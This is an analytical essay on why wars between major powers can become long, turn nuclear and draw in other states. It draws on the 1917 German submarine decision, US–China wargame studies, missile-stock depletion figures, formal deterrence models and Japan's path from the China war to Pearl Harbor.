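By the end of 1916 Germany had failed to break France at Verdun, and the Allies had failed to break through on the Somme. The British naval blockade was causing severe food shortages in German cities. On 12 December Germany proposed peace talks without stating any terms, and the Allies refused. President Woodrow Wilson asked both sides to say what they were fighting for. Germany again gave no terms. In January the Allies named theirs, which included the restoration of Belgium and Serbia, freedom for several of Austria-Hungary's peoples and the removal of the Ottoman Empire from Europe.

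The German navy proposed to force Britain to make peace by sinking merchant ships without warning. Its submarines had mostly held back from this since 1916, because earlier sinkings had brought Germany close to war with the United States. On 22 December Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty Staff, sent the army's leaders a long memorandum in favour of ending this restraint. He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, and that submarines free to attack without warning could sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. He expected fear to keep away another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping, bringing the loss to 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent of the total. Harvests had been poor, so Britain needed to fetch grain from further away than usual. He concluded that Britain could not bear such a loss and would ask for peace within five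 months, before its next harvest.

Holtzendorff wrote that war with the United States was serious enough to justify every effort to avoid it, but that fear of it should not stop Germany from using its best weapon. The United States had a small army and would need a year or more to send a large one to Europe, and its factories were already supplying the Allies. If Britain gave up by August, American entry would come too late to matter.

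The Kaiser and his advisers met at Pless castle in Silesia on 9 January 1917 to decide whether to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. The army's commanders, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, wanted it. Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, gave his word that no American would land on the Continent. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted for months and still doubted the plan, but he said he could not oppose it if the military thought it essential. The Kaiser approved it, and the campaign began on 1 February. Two days later the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Germany, and on 6 April it declared war.

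The submarines sank as much shipping as Holtzendorff had said they would. Together with Germany's other naval forces, they sank more than 3 million tons in the first five months, including well over 800,000 tons in April alone. But Britain did not ask for peace. It ploughed up grassland to grow more food, managed its shipping more strictly and pressed neutral owners to keep their ships at sea. In May the navy began to gather merchant ships into escorted convoys, and by autumn monthly losses were about half the April peak. About 2 million American soldiers had reached France by the time the war ended.

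This was deliberate escalation, and Germany's leaders had allowed for war with the United States. They erred in the last step of their calculation, where they assumed that losing enough tonnage would make Britain surrender. They had no evidence for this comparable to their shipping figures. They had worked out in great detail the damage the submarines could do, but had given far less thought to how the British would respond.

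Several of the mechanisms fit the German case. Germany's rulers thought that time favoured the enemy, and they feared the political effects at home of making peace without gains. The chancellor's decision to give in at Pless looks much like Tierney's fatalism, combined with the navy's confidence in its own methods. But Hindenburg and Ludendorff thought the plan would probably work, so they weren't gambling in Downs and Rocke's sense. It was also less certain than it seemed that time was against Germany. Revolution broke out in Russia five weeks after the campaign began, and Britain was running short of means to pay for American supplies before American entry into the war brought it government loans.

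### Why a war between the United States and China might be long

Predictions about a war between two nuclear-armed major powers rest only on theory and on analogies to cases like these. In 2017 the political scientist Joshua Rovner proposed a theory that combines technology, geography and domestic politics. The Chinese and American militaries each hope to win early by attacking the networks that let the other see, communicate and command. Chinese doctrine describes paralysing the enemy's systems, and American planners have considered strikes on command posts and missile sites in China. These hopes make a war easier to start, but the attacks may not end it. China is strongest on and near the Asian mainland and the United States is strongest at sea, so each can pull back to areas where the other would struggle to defeat it. Nationalism and fear for their own positions would also make it hard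 for leaders to concede.

Rovner's most important point is that the measures that reduce the danger of nuclear war make a long conventional war more likely. Attacks on the Chinese mainland might shorten a war, but they could also threaten China's nuclear forces or appear to do so. A safer approach is to blockade China from a distance without attacking the mainland. The retired Marine officer T. X. Hammes proposed this in 2012 under the name "offshore control", and he accepted that it would take patience.

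The trade-off may be worse than that, because a long war has its own nuclear risk. Suppose that attacks on the mainland carry a 2 per cent monthly risk of nuclear use and end the war in six months, while restraint cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent a month but the war lasts two years. The total risk is about 11 per cent either way. These numbers are invented, and restraint might cut the monthly risk by far more, but a government choosing restraint still has to consider how long the war will then last.

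CNAS reaches a similar conclusion in *Rolling the Iron Dice*, for somewhat different reasons. Both countries plan for a decisive conventional victory and can do each other great harm, but neither can deliver a knockout blow. Because both would use up their best munitions early, neither could stop the other from rebuilding. Nuclear weapons would limit what each dared to attack while tempting both to take risks to keep an advantage. The fighting could continue long after both sides had lost any prospect of gaining from it, because leaders and the public might not know how the war was going.

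This last point matters for Slantchev's theory, in which wars end because the belligerents learn from them. If both sides begin by destroying satellites and cutting communications, and fill the gap with propaganda, they will learn less from the battles. In a war at sea and in the air, there may be no front line to show who is winning. CNAS describes its study as a first attempt without much analytic precision. The study makes a good case that a long war is possible, but it provides no way to estimate how likely one is.

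More recently, *The protraction trap* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that these causes reinforce one another. In its scenario, which fits Taiwan, an unnamed attacker lands troops across a stretch of water. The landing stalls with heavy losses, but the attacker's government cannot withdraw because it has called the territory its own. The defender's aircraft take refuge at airfields in neighbouring countries, which then become targets, and more governments now have a say in the terms of peace. Strikes on the attacker's mainland might break the deadlock, but fear of nuclear war rules them out. As losses mount, each government finds it harder to justify stopping.

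The loop is plausible, but each step in it is a judgement about how governments would behave, and the argument would fail if an early step were wrong. The Strategist also expects time to favour the United States and its allies, because they could mobilise their industries while the attacker lost its seaborne trade. The analysis that Williams and colleagues cite suggests the opposite, with China's shipyards beginning to give it an advantage within weeks. This disagreement is a reason to expect a long war, because neither government has cause to settle if each believes that time is on its side. A government that comes to believe time is against it is in the position that Germany's leaders thought they were in at Pless.

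### The case for a short war

Some wars give reason to doubt all this. Freedman is sceptical of plans for quick victory but lists several wars that were won quickly. Israel defeated a coalition of Arab states in less than a week in 1967, India defeated Pakistan in 13 days in 1971, and Britain retook the Falkland Islands fairly quickly in 1982. He also argues that limited aims make compromise easier. In 1991 the United States set out to expel Iraq from Kuwait, not to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and stopped when it had done so. Egypt crossed the Suez Canal in 1973 to force direct talks with Israel, and it got them even though its army was pushed back.

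A war over Taiwan could have an early and obvious result. If China took the island before American forces arrived in strength, Washington would have to decide whether to start a much harder campaign to retake it. If China lost most of its landing ships in the first weeks, it could not try again until it had built more. Either result would give both governments the kind of clear information that, in Slantchev's theory, ends wars. Fear of nuclear war could also push them to stop fighting. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly only a few times. India and Pakistan did so for less than three months in 1999 and for four days in May 2025, but neither of those wars involved the United States or China.

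China's own record offers some support. It fought India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, each for about a month. Both times it declared that it had made its point and withdrew most or all of its troops from the ground they had taken. But it didn't face another major power in either war, and its leaders had not told the public that the country they were invading was part of China. Withdrawal from Taiwan would be much harder to present as a success.

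Freedman thinks quick victories have become the exception. Since the end of the Cold War, he says, early successes have more often faltered and left wars harder to end. In several of the short wars he cites, the loser had no practical way to continue. Pakistan's army in East Pakistan was surrounded, and Argentina could not retake the Falklands. But either the United States or China would still have a large economy, intact territory and the means to rebuild after losing the opening battle. A short war therefore seems most likely if one side's failure is plain within weeks, before heavy losses make it politically dangerous to stop.

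## How a long conventional war can lead to nuclear use

If nobody wins or gives up in the opening weeks, a war between nuclear-armed major powers could turn nuclear in two main ways. One is depletion, in which both sides use up their best conventional missiles and a few nuclear weapons start to look like an efficient replacement. The other is erosion, in which conventional attacks damage the enemy's nuclear forces, perhaps unintentionally, until its leaders fear they will soon be unable to retaliate. Neither process has led to nuclear use in a war.

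### Why running out of missiles matters

As a long war depletes a country's conventional missiles, each strike takes a larger share of those left, while a nuclear weapon remains as powerful as it was at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that closing an island air base for a few days takes 60 conventional missiles. A country with 600 missiles would use a tenth of its stock, but once it had only 90 left, it would use two-thirds. One nuclear weapon would be enough to close the base. It would also need less precise information about the target, which helps after weeks of fighting have damaged satellites, radars and communications.

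CNAS studied this problem in *Over the Brink* through two tabletop exercises, in which teams of experts play the governments and talk through their moves. Both were set in the second month of an imagined war over Taiwan. The Economist's *If a China and America war went nuclear, who would win?* gives the setting as day 45 of a war in 2032. *Over the Brink* concedes that 40 days may not seem protracted, but argues that both sides would by then have used up much of their military strength. The designers avoided a later date because they doubted they could write a believable scenario for the sixth or twelfth month.

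In the war games "Spike the Ball" and "Cold Stop", the organisers scripted a limited Chinese nuclear strike on several American military targets at the end of the first move. The targets included Guam and Kwajalein Atoll, which matter greatly to American forces in the Pacific, and an aircraft-carrier group. China was slightly ahead in the war when it struck in "Spike the Ball" and slightly behind in "Cold Stop", and in both games its aim was to end the war on favourable terms. The teams played freely for two or three turns after the strike.

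The American players had trouble finding a good response. Most of the attractive targets were on the Chinese mainland, where a nuclear strike would be much more likely to lead to general nuclear war. The safer targets were few, mainly warships and Chinese bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, and the United States lacked suitable weapons to hit them. Its most advanced conventional missiles would have run out by day 45, and it no longer has a nuclear anti-ship missile. A nuclear cruise missile planned for the 2030s could go on submarines, but using a submarine as a visible warning would reveal its position.

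The players also disagreed sharply about whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons at all. CNAS thinks such a split could lead a real government to give in, compromise or respond in a way that fails to stop further strikes. Players treated nuclear strikes on American allies as turning points in the war.

CNAS concluded that the two sides might keep exchanging nonstrategic nuclear strikes without reaching general nuclear war. Part of the reason is geography. Cold War plans for central Europe called for using many nuclear weapons against armies spread out near towns. In the Pacific, a few weapons exploding in the air could destroy ships at sea or airfields on small islands while killing far fewer civilians. CNAS worries that this would make nuclear use seem more tolerable.

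### The conventional-nuclear crossfade

CNAS used the games and further research to develop a model it calls the "conventional-nuclear crossfade", after the sound-mixing technique of lowering one track while raising another. On Kahn's ladder, almost every nuclear attack sits above every conventional one. In its summary of the study, CNAS (2024) argues that some conventional strikes could carry more risk of escalation than some nuclear ones. For example, China's leaders might feel more threatened by a wave of conventional missiles against their command centres than by one nuclear explosion over a warship far from land.

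Conventional war between nuclear powers already carries some risk of nuclear war, which can make the added risk of using a nuclear weapon look small. In a hypothetical example, another month of conventional strikes on the enemy's mainland carries an 8 per cent chance of general nuclear war, and a single nuclear strike at sea carries a 10 per cent chance. A government that has run out of safer options may see an added risk of only 2 percentage points. But that comparison works only if the nuclear strike replaces the conventional ones, because a government that does both runs both risks.

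The model also depends on leaders judging nuclear weapons by the damage they do. Schelling gave a good reason to doubt this, since enemies tend to keep limits that rest on a difference of kind, and explosions of different sizes differ only in degree. An American president who had lost 5,000 sailors on a carrier would probably not choose a response by comparing blast areas. CNAS accepts that nobody can know how a president would respond. The Economist adds that there was little evidence at the time that China had any low-yield nuclear weapons.

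Because the first strike was scripted, the games provide no evidence about whether China would make it. They provide better evidence about what the United States could do next, because the shortage of suitable targets and weapons comes from geography and equipment and would exist however the nuclear exchange began. The finding about general nuclear war is much weaker, because even if the true chance of general war after such a strike were 50 per cent, two games would both avoid it a quarter of the time. Two or three turns may also be too few to show a slower slide into general war.

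### Games that left the choice to the players

CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023) describes two earlier games, played in the summer of 2022, in which the teams playing China chose their own moves. China had about 700 nuclear warheads in the game set in 2027 and more than 1,000 in the one set in 2030. Both teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out of the war, but neither saw much reason to use a nuclear weapon early, because China's conventional forces were strong enough without one. One team did strike Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon in response to American attacks on mainland China.

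Neither side in those games believed the other's threats. Many American players put too much faith in their larger arsenal, while the Chinese teams were willing to consider a limited strike because they did not expect a nuclear reply. This combination is dangerous because each side expected the other to hold back.

Comparing the two CNAS studies does not test whether the risk of nuclear use rises as a war goes on. Nuclear use seems unattractive early in a war and tempting later in these studies, but the players made the decision in the first pair of games, while it was scripted in the second. The strike on Guam also followed an attack on Chinese territory and had little to do with empty stockpiles.

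A larger set of games offers a better test. For *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* (2024), Cancian and Heginbotham modified a wargame from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. They ran it 15 times, and three games ended in what they call a nuclear holocaust. According to the report's text, as reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2024), Chinese teams facing defeat went first in seven of the eight cases of nuclear use. In the eighth, an American team went first because it wrongly believed it was losing.

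Pressure on the Chinese teams grew between the third and fifth weeks, as they lost the ships that carried and supplied their invasion force. Many thought a clear defeat might bring down Communist Party rule, so they took the risk of using nuclear weapons to try to change the course of a war they were losing. The loss of ships was a kind of depletion, but efficiency had little to do with the decision, because nuclear weapons could not carry troops across the Taiwan Strait. The timing also reflects the game's combat model, which tended to give China early success followed by setbacks.

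The American side can come under pressure too. In the Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, Keay and Peters (2026) describe an exercise set three weeks into a war in 2030. The American-led side ran short of precision munitions and nonstrategic nuclear weapons, and its early reluctance to risk escalation ended in conventional defeat. This was one exercise with 15 players, run by an institute that campaigns for conservative policies. The exercise's stated purpose was to find gaps in American capabilities, so it was likely to find some.

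These games feature in a dispute over whether the United States needs more nonstrategic nuclear weapons. CNAS suggests considering a small number of nuclear anti-ship missiles. *Project Atom 2025* (The Republic of Agora, 2025) concludes that Washington may have to rely more on nuclear weapons in both short and long conflicts. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* uses the 15 CSIS games to argue that the current arsenal is sufficient. The CSIS games support the sceptics on one point. Cancian and Heginbotham found that diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to stop China from gambling, and new missiles would not give a losing government a face-saving way out.

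### How fast real stocks run down

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and paused with a ceasefire in April, provides recent figures from a war involving one major power. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) summarises the CSIS estimates used by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Patriot and THAAD interceptors shoot down incoming missiles, while Tomahawks and Precision Strike Missiles attack ground targets. The last column shows when stocks would run out at the average rate of use.

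| Weapon | Used in 39 days | Estimated pre-war stock | Share used | Days until empty at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptors | 1,060–1,430 | 2,330 | 45–61% | 64–86 |
| THAAD interceptors | 190–290 | about 360 | 53–81% | 48–74 |
| Tomahawk missiles | at least 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 33% | about 117 |
| Precision Strike Missiles | – | – | about 45% | about 87 |

Iran is a much weaker opponent than China, so a war over Taiwan would probably use up these weapons faster, although commanders might ration them. The figures make it plausible that the United States would be short of its best missiles by day 45, as CNAS assumed, but they don't prove it.

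Weapons take much longer to replace than to use. The IISS expects the most depleted stocks to take three years or more to rebuild, and the weapons used against Iran are the same types that protect American forces and allies in the western Pacific. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) describes a window of vulnerability that lasts until stocks pass their pre-war levels and reach the higher levels planners want. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) reports that experts do not expect new contracts or cheaper weapons to solve the problem immediately.

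The size of the shortage is politically sensitive. In August an official told ABC News of severe shortages (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*, 2026), though analysts thought the United States could still return to full-scale war with Iran. President Trump reacted angrily to such reports, according to Scribner's *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026). By November, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short.

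American shortages are mainly evidence of how tempted the United States would be to use nuclear weapons. If the United States has few interceptors left, more of China's conventional missiles will get through, and China will have less need of nuclear ones. In the CNAS games, China made the first nuclear strike. The case for such a strike depends on how quickly China would run out of its own conventional missiles, which the figures from Iran don't show.

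Shortages can also make a war less intense for a while. By the winter of 1914–15, the armies on the Western Front were short of shells, so they rationed fire and built factories. Russia, unlike those armies, had nuclear weapons when it fired much of its stock of precision missiles early in its full-scale war against Ukraine. It made nuclear threats but dealt with the shortage by buying drones from Iran and shells from North Korea and by expanding its own production. Russia's leaders had time to do this because they were not facing immediate defeat. That fits the CSIS games, in which the prospect of defeat created more pressure for nuclear use than anything else.

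### When conventional attacks threaten nuclear forces

A government with plenty of missiles may still consider nuclear use if it thinks it is losing its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Barry Posen, who had warned in the 1980s about NATO attacks on Soviet forces, argued in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* that ordinary conventional operations could cause this fear unintentionally. Military organisations prefer to attack, and civilian leaders often don't know enough about military plans to notice which attacks might threaten nuclear forces. The confusion of war can also keep the attacker from knowing what it has hit and the other side from knowing the reason for the attack.

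A long war raises the risk of nuclear use because losses to a country's nuclear forces add up. A navy with six missile submarines that loses one every two months will lose half of them in six months, even if the enemy is hunting submarines of every kind and not singling out those that carry missiles. Each loss also matters more than the one before because fewer submarines remain.

James Acton extended the argument to command and warning systems in a 2018 article. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles heading for the United States, but they also detect conventional missiles and help regional defences shoot them down. In a conventional war, China would have good reason to attack the satellites so that more of its missiles got through. US leaders could mistake this for an attempt to blind the United States before a nuclear strike, a problem Acton called "misinterpreted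 warning". Earlier in 2018, the US government had said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning systems.

Acton also described a "damage-limitation window". A government may hope to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying some of the enemy's missiles before launch and intercepting others. It needs sensors and communications to do this, and if it is losing them, it may feel that it has to act while they still work. The side with the larger nuclear arsenal can therefore feel this pressure even if its ability to retaliate is safe.

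The DF-26, a Chinese missile that can reach Guam, shows how entanglement could work in a war over Taiwan. It can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and analysts think that crews may be able to switch between them quickly. China has built many more of its launchers in recent years. An escalation might run as follows:

1. American commanders want to stop DF-26s from hitting ships and air bases. They cannot tell which launchers carry nuclear warheads, so they attack every launcher they can find.
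2. Their aircraft need a way through Chinese air defences, so they also bomb radars and communications. Some of these help China to detect a nuclear attack or to control its nuclear forces.
3. China's leaders learn that they have lost several launchers, including nuclear ones, and that some of their radars have gone dark. A missile submarine has also stopped reporting. The Americans may have sunk it, or its radio may have failed.
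4. They have to guess what the Americans are doing. All of these events fit an attempt to win the conventional war, but they also fit preparation for a nuclear first strike.
5. As a precaution, China moves nuclear warheads out of storage and disperses its mobile missiles. American intelligence sees the movement but can't tell whether China is protecting its weapons or getting ready to fire them.
6. Both governments now fear waiting. China might use one or two nuclear weapons to make the attacks stop. The United States might attack the launchers harder because it thinks they are about to fire.

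In the first five steps, no one wants a nuclear war, and each decision is reasonable given what the people making it know. AI that makes mobile launchers easier to find could speed up the early steps and make the fourth more frightening.

Caitlin Talmadge examined this danger for China in 2017. She judged that an American conventional campaign would threaten a large part of China's nuclear arsenal but not all of it. She thought China's inferences about American intentions would matter more than the physical damage. Chinese leaders might believe before a war that the United States would never try to disarm them, but they would have much less reason to believe it once the United States was bombing their territory. They might then use a few nuclear weapons for military advantage or to force the United States to stop, despite China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

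### Does a larger Chinese arsenal reduce the danger?

China's nuclear forces have grown a great deal since Talmadge wrote. The US Defense Department estimated China's stockpile to be in the low 200s in 2020 and 500 in 2023, when it expected China to have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. China has also built more than 300 hardened silos for long-range missiles. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of China's warheads would leave 20 from a stockpile of 200, but 100 from a stockpile of 1,000. With the larger force, China's government should be much less alarmed by losing some DF-26 launchers, because it could still retaliate.

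In *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2024) judge that China already has a secure second-strike capability. If they are right, the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them should be weaker than it was in Posen's or Talmadge's cases. But they still list "use it or lose it" and three kinds of entanglement among 17 possible routes to Chinese first use, and they recommend taking even unlikely routes seriously.

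The larger arsenal may also create new dangers. CNAS sees signs that China is moving towards a policy of launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. Missiles in silos would then depend heavily on warning radars and satellites, so an American strike on a warning radar could be more alarming than before, even though China has more warheads. A varied arsenal also offers more ways to use a single weapon, as the Chinese teams found in *Avoiding the Brink*. China's build-up therefore probably reduces the risk of a desperate attack to avoid being disarmed, but it may increase the risk of a limited, deliberate strike.

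Geist and colleagues conclude that the choice of targets affects escalation more than anything else the United States controls. They advise the Air Force to prepare several sets of targets that would achieve similar military results, so that a president who rules out the most dangerous ones still has options. They also want American forces to be able to defeat an invasion with few or no strikes on the mainland. But leaving launchers and radars there alone puts American aircraft and bases at greater risk. Limiting strikes could also lead to the trade-off Rovner described, in which restraint makes each month safer but the war longer.

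### Would more conventional strength help?

Depletion and erosion both take time, so a government might try to reduce the nuclear risk by arming heavily enough to win quickly. Schram (2025) models this idea mathematically in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*. A defender chooses how much to spend on conventional forces, which sets *p*, its chance of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to issue a challenge. If challenged, the defender decides whether to fight. At any moment, the war can end in a conventional victory or, through accident or misunderstanding, in a nuclear exchange.

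The nuclear exchange arrives at a constant rate *n*. Conventional victory arrives at the rate α/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where α is a constant that controls how quickly wars end. The chance that a war turns nuclear before it ends conventionally, *r*(*p*), is therefore

*r*(*p*) = *n* / (*n* + α/[*p*(1 − *p*)]).

The chance of nuclear use is highest when the sides are evenly matched, because such wars last longest. With invented values of *n* = 0.02 a year and α = 0.1, an even war lasts 2.4 years on average and has a 4.8 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has either a 90 or a 10 per cent chance of winning, the war lasts about 11 months on average and the risk falls to 1.8 per cent. A weak country that arms itself until it can fight on equal terms therefore raises the risk in any war that follows, and it must become much stronger than its enemy to bring the risk back down.

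To deter a war, the defender must meet two conditions. It has to be strong enough to prefer fighting to giving way, and it has to make war unattractive to the challenger. In Schram's model these require

*p* ≥ 1 − α*v*<sub>D</sub>/(*c*<sub>D</sub> + *nN*<sub>D</sub>) and *p* ≥ α*v*<sub>C</sub>/(*c*<sub>C</sub> + *nN*<sub>C</sub>).

Here *v* is the value of the prize to each side, *c* is the cost of conventional fighting per unit of time, and *N* is the loss from a nuclear exchange. D and C stand for the defender and the challenger. A higher *n* makes war worse for both sides, so the defender needs more strength to be willing to fight but less to deter the challenger.

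The table gives an invented example with α = 0.1, *c* = 1 and *N* = 100. The prize is worth 5 to the defender and 4 to the challenger when the stakes are low, and 9 and 7 when they are high.

| Stakes | Nuclear risk, *n* | *p* at which the defender will fight | *p* that puts off the challenger | *p* needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
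| High | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Nuclear risk can therefore raise or lower the conventional spending needed for deterrence. Schram suggests that this risk made West Germany cheaper to defend during the Cold War, because both sides cared so much about the country that NATO's willingness to fight was not the main problem. In places that mattered less to both superpowers, the same risk made promises to fight less credible, so deterrence needed larger conventional forces. If Taiwan matters much more to Beijing than to Washington, it fits neither case neatly, and the model yields no general result.

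The model may also explain why nuclear-armed states sometimes use overwhelming force instead of restraint. In November 1956, 30,000 Soviet troops surrounded Budapest and crushed the Hungarian revolution in about eight days. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later told his son that events had moved so fast that the Americans may have had no time to intervene. Schram sees this as consistent with a wish to avoid a long crisis that might turn nuclear, though he accepts that governments have many other reasons to end a revolution quickly.

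Two of the model's assumptions fit a war over Taiwan poorly. First, it covers only accidental and inadvertent nuclear escalation over stakes that neither side considers existential, so it leaves out a losing government that chooses to use nuclear weapons. One-sided wars are the safest in Schram's model, but Chinese teams in the CSIS games were most dangerous when they were clearly losing. Second, the model keeps *n* constant however the war is fought and however long it lasts. Depletion and erosion would both raise *n* over time, and a campaign strong enough to win quickly might require the strikes on launchers and radars that frighten the other side. If those strikes tripled *n* from 0.02 to 0.06, the short, one-sided war in the earlier example would have a 5.1 per cent chance of turning nuclear, slightly more than the long, evenly matched one.

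## How a local war draws in other states

The nuclear dangers described so far arise between two sides, but other states can also join a war. Each brings territory that others may attack, thresholds that others may misread and demands that a peace settlement has to meet. Shirkey, in *Which Wars Spread?*, notes that interstate wars with outside military intervention are longer and deadlier than those without it. Intervention can prolong a war and make it deadlier, but a long and destructive war also gives outsiders more time and more reasons to join.

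### Why other states join

Some pressures can draw other states into a war within days of the first shots. A defence treaty may oblige a state to fight. A state may also lie on an invasion route, as Belgium did in August 1914, when Germany's plan for defeating France required marching through it. A country that hosts a belligerent's bases gives the other side a military reason to attack it, even if its government would rather stay out.

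Other pressures build up as a war goes on. Opportunists wait to see who is losing or too busy to resist before attacking. Italy declared war on France on 10 June 1940, when the French army was close to collapse. Trading states are drawn in when belligerents that cannot win on land try to cut off each other's supplies, as Germany did with its submarine campaign in 1917. Belligerents also seek help from other states. North Korea signed a defence treaty with Russia in June 2024 and sent more than 10,000 troops that autumn, over two and a half years into the war in Ukraine.

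A stalemate can lead the original belligerents to widen the war too. In its 2020 study, CNAS expects that the United States would turn to horizontal escalation if it could not win at the point of attack and would not risk using more destructive weapons. The hope of a new ally can also keep a war going. In both world wars, the prospect of American entry encouraged Britain to fight on.

### How often wars spread, and when

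Most wars do not spread far. Siverson and Starr (1990), in *Opportunity, willingness, and the diffusion of war*, looked at 3,746 cases between 1816 and 1965, each covering one state in one year. The state joined an ongoing war in only 2.5 per cent of them. Among states with a warring neighbour, a warring ally or both, the figure was 6.4 per cent. A minor power that had both a shared border and a defence pact with a belligerent was about twelve times as likely to join as the average state, and a major power in the same position about four times as likely. Few states were in that position, so the last two figures are less certain.

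Shirkey asked which wars attract outsiders. He expected it to be wars with a commitment problem, because their larger aims threaten other states and make the belligerents readier to offer territory or aid to anyone who helps. To test this he used shifts in power before a war as a rough sign of a commitment problem. For two states, A and B, where B is the one in relative decline, the shift over five years is

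1 − (A₁ × B₂)/(A₂ × B₁),

where the letters stand for each state's score on an index of national capabilities and the numbers for the start and end of the period. If A's score rises from 10 to 12 while B's stays at 10, the shift is 0.17. The average was about 0.2.

His data covered 79 wars between 1816 and 2008. For each war, every state not involved at the start counted as one case. The table gives his estimates for a great power that borders the war and is in the same region. A "large" shift is one standard deviation above the average.

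| When the state joins | Since 1945, average shift | Since 1945, large shift | Before 1945, average shift | Before 1945, large shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Later | 4.4% | 7.0% | 24.2% | 34.2% |

A distant minor power had around a 0.1 per cent chance of joining. The figures since 1945 are lower mostly because there are more states, so each one is less likely to join. They aren't evidence that the typical war now attracts far fewer outsiders.

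Defence pacts made states much more likely to join a war in its first month. By Shirkey's coefficients, a pact with a belligerent would raise the 0.8 per cent in the table to about 9 per cent. He found no effect after the first month, probably because the allies who meant to keep their promises had already joined. Ententes, which are looser agreements to cooperate, had an effect only after the first month.

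The timing of interventions suggests that long wars draw in other states more by leaving them more time to join than by becoming steadily more dangerous. Of the 99 interventions in Shirkey's source, 27 came in the first 30 days, and the other 72 were spread over all the later months of all the wars. The rate of joining was therefore highest at the start, even though most interventions came later. A few wars also had later waves of intervention.

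In the First World War, seven states joined the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia within a month, and ten more joined over the next three years, from the Ottoman Empire in November 1914 to Brazil in October 1917, according to the list of main declarations of war in Vasquez's *Contagion and War* (2018). Vasquez identifies six ways in which the war spread: alliances, shared borders, territorial rivalry, opportunity, economic dependence and brute force. In *1914*, a chapter of the same book, he attributes the entry of Europe's major states to a failed contest of threats between allies, and that of Japan and the Ottoman Empire to the chance to gain territory. He presents these explanations as hypotheses because a single war can't confirm them. An earlier study, *The ConflictSpace of Cataclysm* (2011), found that alliances, rivalries and territorial disputes had all become denser between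 1900 and 1913, so a local war had more ways to spread.

In 1980 Yoshinobu Yamamoto and Stuart Bremer found that a major power was more likely to enter a war if other major powers had done so, and less likely if they had stayed out. Corbetta and Dixon (2005), in *Danger Beyond Dyads*, found strong support for this pattern in disputes since 1946.

In an invented example, three outside powers decide in turn whether to join a war. If each has a 20 per cent chance of joining whatever the others do, all three stay out of 51 per cent of wars and all three join 0.8 per cent. Suppose instead that one power's entry makes the others more likely to join. The first still has a 20 per cent chance, but each of the others has a 50 per cent chance if someone has already joined and a 10 per cent chance if nobody has. The average number of joiners hardly changes, at about 0.6 per war, but all three now stay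 out of 65 per cent of wars and all three join 5 per cent, about six times as many as before. There can therefore be a real danger of a very large war even after a long record of wars that stayed local.

Outsiders can also take sides without fighting. Corbetta and Dixon examined 314 pairs of states that had at least one military dispute lasting more than a day. Outsiders took sides in disputes between 176 of the pairs. Of the 1,809 interventions, 71 per cent were diplomatic and only 23 per cent were military, which included threats and arms supplies.

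### Japan, from China to Pearl Harbor

Japan's war with China began with a skirmish near Beijing in July 1937. The army minister told the emperor that it would be over in about a month. Japanese troops took Shanghai and then the capital, Nanjing. In January 1938 Japan announced that it would no longer deal with China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, which left it with no one to negotiate peace with. Japanese troops took the inland city of Wuhan that October, and Chiang moved his government further up the Yangtze to Chongqing and fought on. Japan held most of China's big cities and railways, but taking more of them was not ending the war.

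Japan then tried to cut off Chiang's foreign supplies. Two of the main routes were a railway from French Indochina and a road from British-ruled Burma. Germany's defeat of France in June 1940 gave Japan an opportunity to block them. Britain, fighting alone, agreed to close the Burma Road for three months, and in September Japanese troops moved into northern Indochina. That month Japan also signed an alliance with Germany and Italy, hoping to deter the United States from interfering.

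Fighting in China used up fuel and metal that Japan could not produce. Japan bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940 to discourage further expansion, but this made Japan's leaders more eager to control their own supplies, above all the oil of the Dutch East Indies. In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, which put its aircraft within reach of Malaya and the approaches to the Indies.

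President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets. Some historians think he meant to let a limited oil trade continue, and that officials turned the freeze into a full embargo by refusing to release money for the purchases. Oil sales to Japan stopped, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile also froze Japanese assets.

Japan now had a deadline, because its oil reserves would last less than two years and its navy kept using them during negotiations. The United States wanted Japan to leave China, but the army refused to give up territory it had fought for four years and lost many lives to take. If Japan seized the Indies, it would have to ship the oil home past the American-held Philippines, and Japanese planners assumed that the United States would fight. On 7 December 1941, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from intervening, and within hours struck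 British and American territories across Asia and the Pacific.

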